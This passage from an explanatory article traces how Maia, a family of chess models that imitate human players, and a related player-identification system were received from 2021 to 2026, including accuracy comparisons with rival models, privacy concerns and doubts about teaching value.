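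The same commenter made a better objection, that the system might simply be sorting players by strength. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues had checked this by testing only players rated close to 1900, and the system identified 92.6% of them. Having fewer candidates makes the task easier, but the result rules out strength as the main explanation.

### Was it Maia?

ChessTech's *Maia can guess the player from anonymous games* (2022) credited Maia with the work of a stylometry system, which was a separate network. The system reused some of Maia's design for processing positions, but it compares players and can't play chess, whereas Maia predicts moves. ChessTech also reported that the researchers trained the system on 100 games from each of 3,000 players, but those were the reference games for the test, and the training set was far larger.

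The confusion is understandable, because the team had earlier used Maia for the same task. They trained a personalised Maia for each of 400 players and checked which one best predicted the moves in an unidentified player's games. By coincidence, Microsoft Research had also reported 86% accuracy for that method with ten games. With 100 games, accuracy reached 98%. But when the team compared the two methods on games with the opening moves removed, the personalised Maias identified 55% of the 400 players and the new system identified 95%.

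Later research made ChessTech's headline more accurate. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a Maia-based model that learns a compact summary of each player's style and identifies players about as well as the earlier methods. The 2021 system remained the standard comparison. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess models that imitate particular grandmasters, treats it as the main reference for recognising players from their moves.

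### Privacy and teaching

In the story, Hutson warned that the system could help identify and track people who believe they are anonymous online. Alexandra Wood, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that "privacy threats are growing rapidly" and that responsible studies like this one are useful because they show how people lose privacy. The Berkman Klein Center (2022) publicised the comment on its site.

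Chess players were less worried. One ChessBase reader called the idea of tracking people through chess "a bunch of crap", and another suggested that rival AIs might fall in love and have a baby. A Lichess user gave a more careful answer in the thread *Interesting Article*, which seems to be about the same story. The user wrote that few online players have many games that can be traced to their real names, so the more likely use was to identify a top grandmaster's latest account.

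The Lichess user was right that the system can only choose among players whose games it already has. In the tests, the player it had to identify was always one of them. But finding a grandmaster's secret account would be harder than the user supposed, at least with the main version of the system. That version had learned only from amateurs and identified fewer than a third of the high-ranked players.

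McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues were concerned about a more modest danger, that somebody could link two accounts belonging to the same person. A player might use a second account to try out new openings in secret, or might not want others to know when they are online. The team also split one person's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. By the system's measure, the two halves differed as much as the games of two different people. Changing openings is therefore a partial defence, though it takes a lot of work. The larger worry was that others could apply the method to driving or mobile phone data.

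The team acted on its own warning by restricting access to its code. In the paper's checklist, it had planned to release the model files once the paper was public, but the project's code page now says the code is not available for download "due to the sensitive nature of our model". Researchers have to ask McIlroy-Young for access. ChessTech reported this correctly.

Anderson again gave teaching as his reason for the work. He told Hutson that engines play in an almost "alien style" and would be more instructive if they tailored their advice to the individual, which first requires capturing how that person plays. Noam Brown, a Meta researcher known for building superhuman poker programs, was enthusiastic about the work.

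But the system only names a player and doesn't describe the player's habits or weaknesses. Even with the first moves removed, its groupings closely matched the openings people prefer, perhaps because an opening still affects the pawn structure long after move 15. A coach would need to know more than a student's favourite openings to decide what to teach.

### BBC Science Focus and the doubts about teaching

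BBC Science Focus's article is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, so it appeared after the Science story. Its headline refers to 25 years of computer dominance, which suggests late 2022 or soon after, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

The article explains the nine models well but gets some details wrong. It calls their levels "professional chess rankings", but they are Lichess ratings of mostly amateur players. It also says readers can play Maia on Lichess at any level from 1100 to 1900, but only three of the nine models were available there.

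It also contains the most useful criticism of Maia's teaching plans in the general press. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said that AI has had "mixed results" in education and that many researchers get distracted by measures such as accuracy and prediction and "do not properly assess the benefits (if any) to the student". Bentley was talking about AI teaching in general, but his criticism applies to Maia-1 because nearly every figure its makers had published measured prediction. He also doubted that software would match a good human teacher, who can judge a student's mood and make them want to learn.

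## How players and developers received the later versions, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 the Maia team agreed with some of the criticism. In the paper on Maia-2, CSSLab wrote that the original models "still cannot power effective algorithmic teaching tools", mainly because the nine networks had been trained separately. They might predict that players at one level would handle a position correctly, players one level up would blunder badly, and players above those would handle it correctly again. The blogger jk_182 had run into the same problem when trying to grade mistakes by level.

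### Maia-2

Maia-2 is a single network that receives the position and the ratings of both players. It learned from 169 million rapid games on Lichess. The main change for players is that one program covers every level and takes the opponent's strength into account. The opponent's rating has only a small effect. CSSLab found that changing it altered the predicted move in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the player's own rating.

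The team measured consistency in two ways. In the first, they counted the positions where the probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. Maia-1 managed this in 1% of positions and Maia-2 in 27%. In the second, they counted the positions where the model predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the right move from there on. That share rose only from about 17% to 22%. The second measure is closer to what jk_182 needed, so the improvement for grading mistakes is smaller than the first pair of figures suggests. (Neither share could reach 100%, since some positions are easy for everybody and others defeat everybody.)

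Maia-2 also predicted moves more accurately, by almost two percentage points on average over the best Maia-1 model.

The same paper includes a rare experiment with human opponents. When people challenged the team's bots on Lichess, the software randomly assigned them Maia-1 or Maia-2. Players asked for a rematch 41.2% of the time against Maia-2 and 40.3% against Maia-1. CSSLab presented this only as a sign that the new model did not reduce engagement. The difference is tiny, and people ask for rematches for many reasons, such as having just lost.

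### The website

Anderson's group opened a test version of its own site on 18 October 2024. Maia Chess (2024) listed games against Maia from any starting position, tactics puzzles, and analysis of a user's Lichess games with Maia and Stockfish side by side. Users could also team up with Maia to play "hand and brain", in which one partner names the piece to move and the other chooses the move.

In *OT*, a Hacker News thread from the same month, a user wanted a computer opponent whose play "feels like that of a typical human player" of a chosen level. A reader replied that Maia "does this reasonably well" and had a few times felt like a human opponent. The reader was recommending the Lichess bots, though, not the new site.

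A larger release followed on 10 July 2025. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) announced a rebuilt analysis page, opening drills and the switch to Maia-2. In a drill, the user starts from the end of a chosen opening and plays on against Maia. Afterwards the site reviews the critical decisions and estimates the rating level at which the user played.

The site opened to everyone later that month but drew little attention on Hacker News. Posting as ashtonanderson (2025), in *Show HN*, Anderson asked readers "what works, what doesn't, what's missing". The post got 7 points, and six months later its only comment was from a reader who thought the bot-or-not game sounded cool and offered no criticism. Hacker News is mostly for programmers, and many good projects get little response there, so the thread is weak evidence about chess players, who were playing the Lichess bots around the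 clock at the time.

### What became of the promised tools

The analysis page does much of what CSSLab proposed in 2020. One graph shows how likely players at each rating are to choose each candidate move, and Stockfish evaluates whether the move is good. A user can therefore look up a blunder and see roughly at what rating players stop making it. A "blunder meter" estimates how often a player of a given rating would play a good, an acceptable or a bad move, which is a sensible measure of a position's difficulty. An ordinary engine can't provide this measure, because a balanced position may still be full of traps.

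But users have to do most of the work of deciding which mistakes to study. In 2021 Anderson told reporters that Maia could separate the mistakes a player should work on from the rest. The 2024 and 2025 announcements describe graphs, maps and meters that a patient user could work this out from, but no ranked list of what to study.

The first version of the site included puzzles, and since July 2025 users have been able to open the full analysis after finishing one.

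Personalised models have progressed mainly as research. The early ones needed thousands of games by one player to clearly outperform an ordinary Maia. Maia Chess now describes a method that captures a player's style "from just 20 of your games", which would make it usable by almost anyone who plays online. But none of the feature lists from 2024 to 2026 includes a model of the user's own play, or the promised assistant that would warn users about errors they were likely to repeat.

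The Turing test planned in early 2021 became bot-or-not. Users look through a real game between a person and a bot and guess which player was the bot. The site ranks users on a leaderboard, but the team's announcements give no overall success rate. A rate near 50%, the result expected from blind guessing, would be better evidence that Maia plays like a human than anything the team has published.

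The announcements and the Maia-2 paper also do not report whether anyone became better at chess. CSSLab wrote that developing learning aids was outside the paper's scope and that Maia-2 "cannot currently replace skilled human tutors and coaches". This is much more cautious than the University of Toronto's 2021 announcement. Peter Bentley's criticism of educational AI therefore still applies.

### Maia-3

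Anderson announced Maia-3 on Lichess on 24 May 2026. According to *Introducing Maia-3* (ashtonanderson, 2026), it covers Lichess blitz ratings from 600 to 2600, or 99% of players. A wider range had been one of Lichess users' oldest requests. Anyone can download the model and its code.

The description of Maia's purpose had also changed. In 2021 Anderson talked mostly about teaching. The 2025 Hacker News post described the project as being about "fun, useful, and novel human-AI collaboration in chess", and in 2026 Maia-3 was meant to help people "enjoy and understand chess through a human lens". Coaching aids were now listed among the things other people might build, along with human-like bots and measures of difficulty. Leaving these to others seems more realistic for a university group.

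Anderson reported these accuracies on a standard set of positions:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-1 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Allie is a rival from another group. Its designers trained it on the written records of games, much as language models are trained on text (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*). It also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Anderson noted that Allie was almost ten times the size of Maia-3.

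Maia-2 leads Maia-1 by only 0.4 percentage points in Maia-3's test, compared with almost two in Maia-2's own paper, probably because Maia-3's test uses blitz games and Maia-2 was trained on slower ones. Accuracy depends heavily on which games the testers choose, so the 57.1% is not directly comparable with the "up to 53%" of the original launch, which came from a different test.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the new network design behind the gain. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item and learns how the squares relate to one another, given the pieces on the board. Nothing in the design is specific to human play. When the team built it into Leela, the engine gained over 100 rating points, and some versions later beat Stockfish in top computer tournaments.

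The Lichess post had about 11,700 views within a day or so. Someone submitted it to Hacker News, where a copy of the page archived the next day showed 2 points and no comments.

### Buffett's comparison

The most detailed response came from a competitor, Marcus Buffett, who makes the chess training product Chessbook and had long wanted a realistic opponent. In an earlier post, *chess move prediction*, Buffett complained that a weakened Stockfish will "mostly still play like a god, then hang an easy tactic". Buffett's *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, published on 19 October 2026, introduced Chessbook-1, which now plays Chessbook's training games, and compared it with Maia-3 and a new version of Allie.

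Buffett tested all three on 28,000 positions from Lichess blitz games played in September 2026, later than any of the models' training data. The set contained 4,000 positions from each of seven rating groups and left out time scrambles, as Maia-3's training had.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% |
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% |

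Buffett called this a statistical tie. It is a good result for Maia-3, which is about one-seventieth the size of Allie 2.0 and was trained on data that ended more than a year before the test games. It also supports Anderson's 57.1%, because it comes from someone with a commercial reason to find a lower number. Maia-2 scored about 50% on the same positions. Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched people's moves only 24% to 40% of the time, so weakened engines still have the fault that the 2020 paper found.

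Stronger players were easier to predict. Maia-3 correctly predicted 48.1% of moves by players rated 600 to 1000 and 62.6% by those above 2600, presumably because good players more often agree on the best move.

Buffett ran a second test on 30,000 positions from rated games at every speed. Allie 2.0 led by about a point in most rating groups, and Chessbook-1 beat Maia-3 by a small margin overall. Buffett conceded that this "isn't really a fair comparison", since Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games.

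### Strength and the clock

Buffett's main criticism was that Maia-3 predicts moves well but is a poorly matched opponent. Maia-3 scored 56 on Buffett's own 100-point scale for matching a player's strength, compared with 48 for Allie 2.0 and 81 for Chessbook-1. Buffett found Maia-3 too strong at low ratings, as players had said of maia1 five years earlier.

A bot that predicts human moves accurately can still play at the wrong strength, depending on how it turns probabilities into moves. If it always plays the most likely move, the averaging effect makes it too strong. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will sometimes play a move that hardly anyone would. Buffett imagines a model that always gives 95% to the right move and 5% to bizarre blunders. Although its predictions would be excellent, it would blunder twice in 40 moves and lose to any competent player. The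 code in CSSLab's *Maia-3* lets users choose either method or something in between, so getting a bot's strength right depends partly on the setting its operator chooses.

Buffett sells a competing product and designed the scale on which it won, so the strength scores need an independent check. The Maia team does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly, but the older bots' Lichess ratings make it easy to believe.

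The complaint about the clock has better support. Maia-3 doesn't see how much time the players have left, and its training data excluded everything after a player first dropped below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, tested what this costs. They first reproduced Anderson's 57.1% on the team's own data. Then they compared Maia-3 with a model of nearly the same size and design that does see the clock, using games from May 2026:

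| Positions tested | Maia-3 | Model with a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without time trouble | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| All blitz | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| All speeds | 55.45% | 56.79% |

The first row follows Maia-3's own test rules. The clock makes little difference overall, but Maia-3 trailed by almost five points when the player to move had under 5% of the starting time left.

The two models in the table also differ in their training data, so to isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu trained a smaller pair on identical games and gave only one the clock data. In severe time trouble, people blundered in 11.6% of positions, the model with clock data in 11.4%, and the model without it in 9.5%. When the researchers gave the first model false clock data showing plenty of time, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%. An early Lichess commenter had wondered about this weakness.

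Adding the type of game and the time pressure also raised the accuracy of *Otter* (2026), another model from outside the Maia team, by 2.38 points. The gain appeared at every rating level, including the lowest. Dziwniel and Lu found a smaller overall gain of 0.73 points with their smaller pair, possibly because the two projects started from different baselines. Neither figure comes from games against people, and Dziwniel and Lu caution that better predictions may not make a bot feel more real.

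### Does Maia share human biases?

Maia Chess claims that Maia "exhibits common human biases". David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, checked this for the 1900 model in work they posted in December 2024. They needed to know because they were using Maia to represent the human in simulated human-machine teams.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) took their list of biases from a book about good moves that people overlook. They collected 10,000 positions in which Maia and a Leela network recommended different moves, and compared the kinds of move each chose. Maia chose more captures and checks, which fits people's preference for forcing moves. It also castled and brought out its pieces more often, as chess teachers recommend. Leela made more moves on the edges of the board, where people tend to look less. People are also supposed to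 overlook retreats, but Maia moved backwards no less often than Leela.

Most of the expected biases therefore appeared. But the comparison shows only that these human biases are stronger in Maia than in Leela, not whether they are as strong as people's. They could even be stronger, which was the complaint of the Lichess players who thought maia1 and maia5 exchanged too many pieces. A comparison with human games would answer the question.

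Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* that Maia misses something about how people think. They programmed textbook rules, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and used them to predict the opening moves of intermediate players. They reported a 25% improvement over Maia. Club players plausibly follow textbook advice in the opening. But the model learned to label individual moves as played or not played, from data balanced between the two, which is easier than choosing one move from about thirty. That difference may partly explain the size of the improvement.

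### Maia inside other products

Chessiverse, a commercial site where people play only against bots, rebuilt all its opponents on Maia-2 in spring 2026. Its co-founder Jonatan Pettersson had spent two and a half years developing a separate system. In *Bots 4.0*, Pettersson (2026) admitted that the separate system's networks suggested "some truly horrendous moves that no human would ever play", especially in endgames. The company kept adding filters to catch these moves, but each fix exposed another gap.

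Now Maia-2 proposes the moves, and Chessiverse's software chooses among them to give each bot its style and strength. Pettersson was happiest with the beginners' bots, which "feel weak, not random". A weak bot has to lose its queen sometimes, but in a way that a person might. The company also advertises bots rated well above 3000. Maia-2 groups all players rated above 2000 together, so those bots presumably get their strength from something other than Maia-2.

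Pettersson, an experienced engine programmer who had deliberately avoided shortcuts, found Maia-2 good enough to replace years of work after about a month of trials. The post announced a product and included no measurements, so it is not evidence that the bots are realistic.

Hobbyists use the models too. In a December 2025 beginner's guide among Lichess' *Chess engine posts*, a user called HollowLeaf builds Maia-2 into a chess application. Maia-3 is easier to adopt because it comes in three sizes, it works with ordinary chess programs, and its smallest version runs without a graphics card. By August 2026, a modest 163 people had starred its code on GitHub, which bookmarks the code but doesn't show that they use it.
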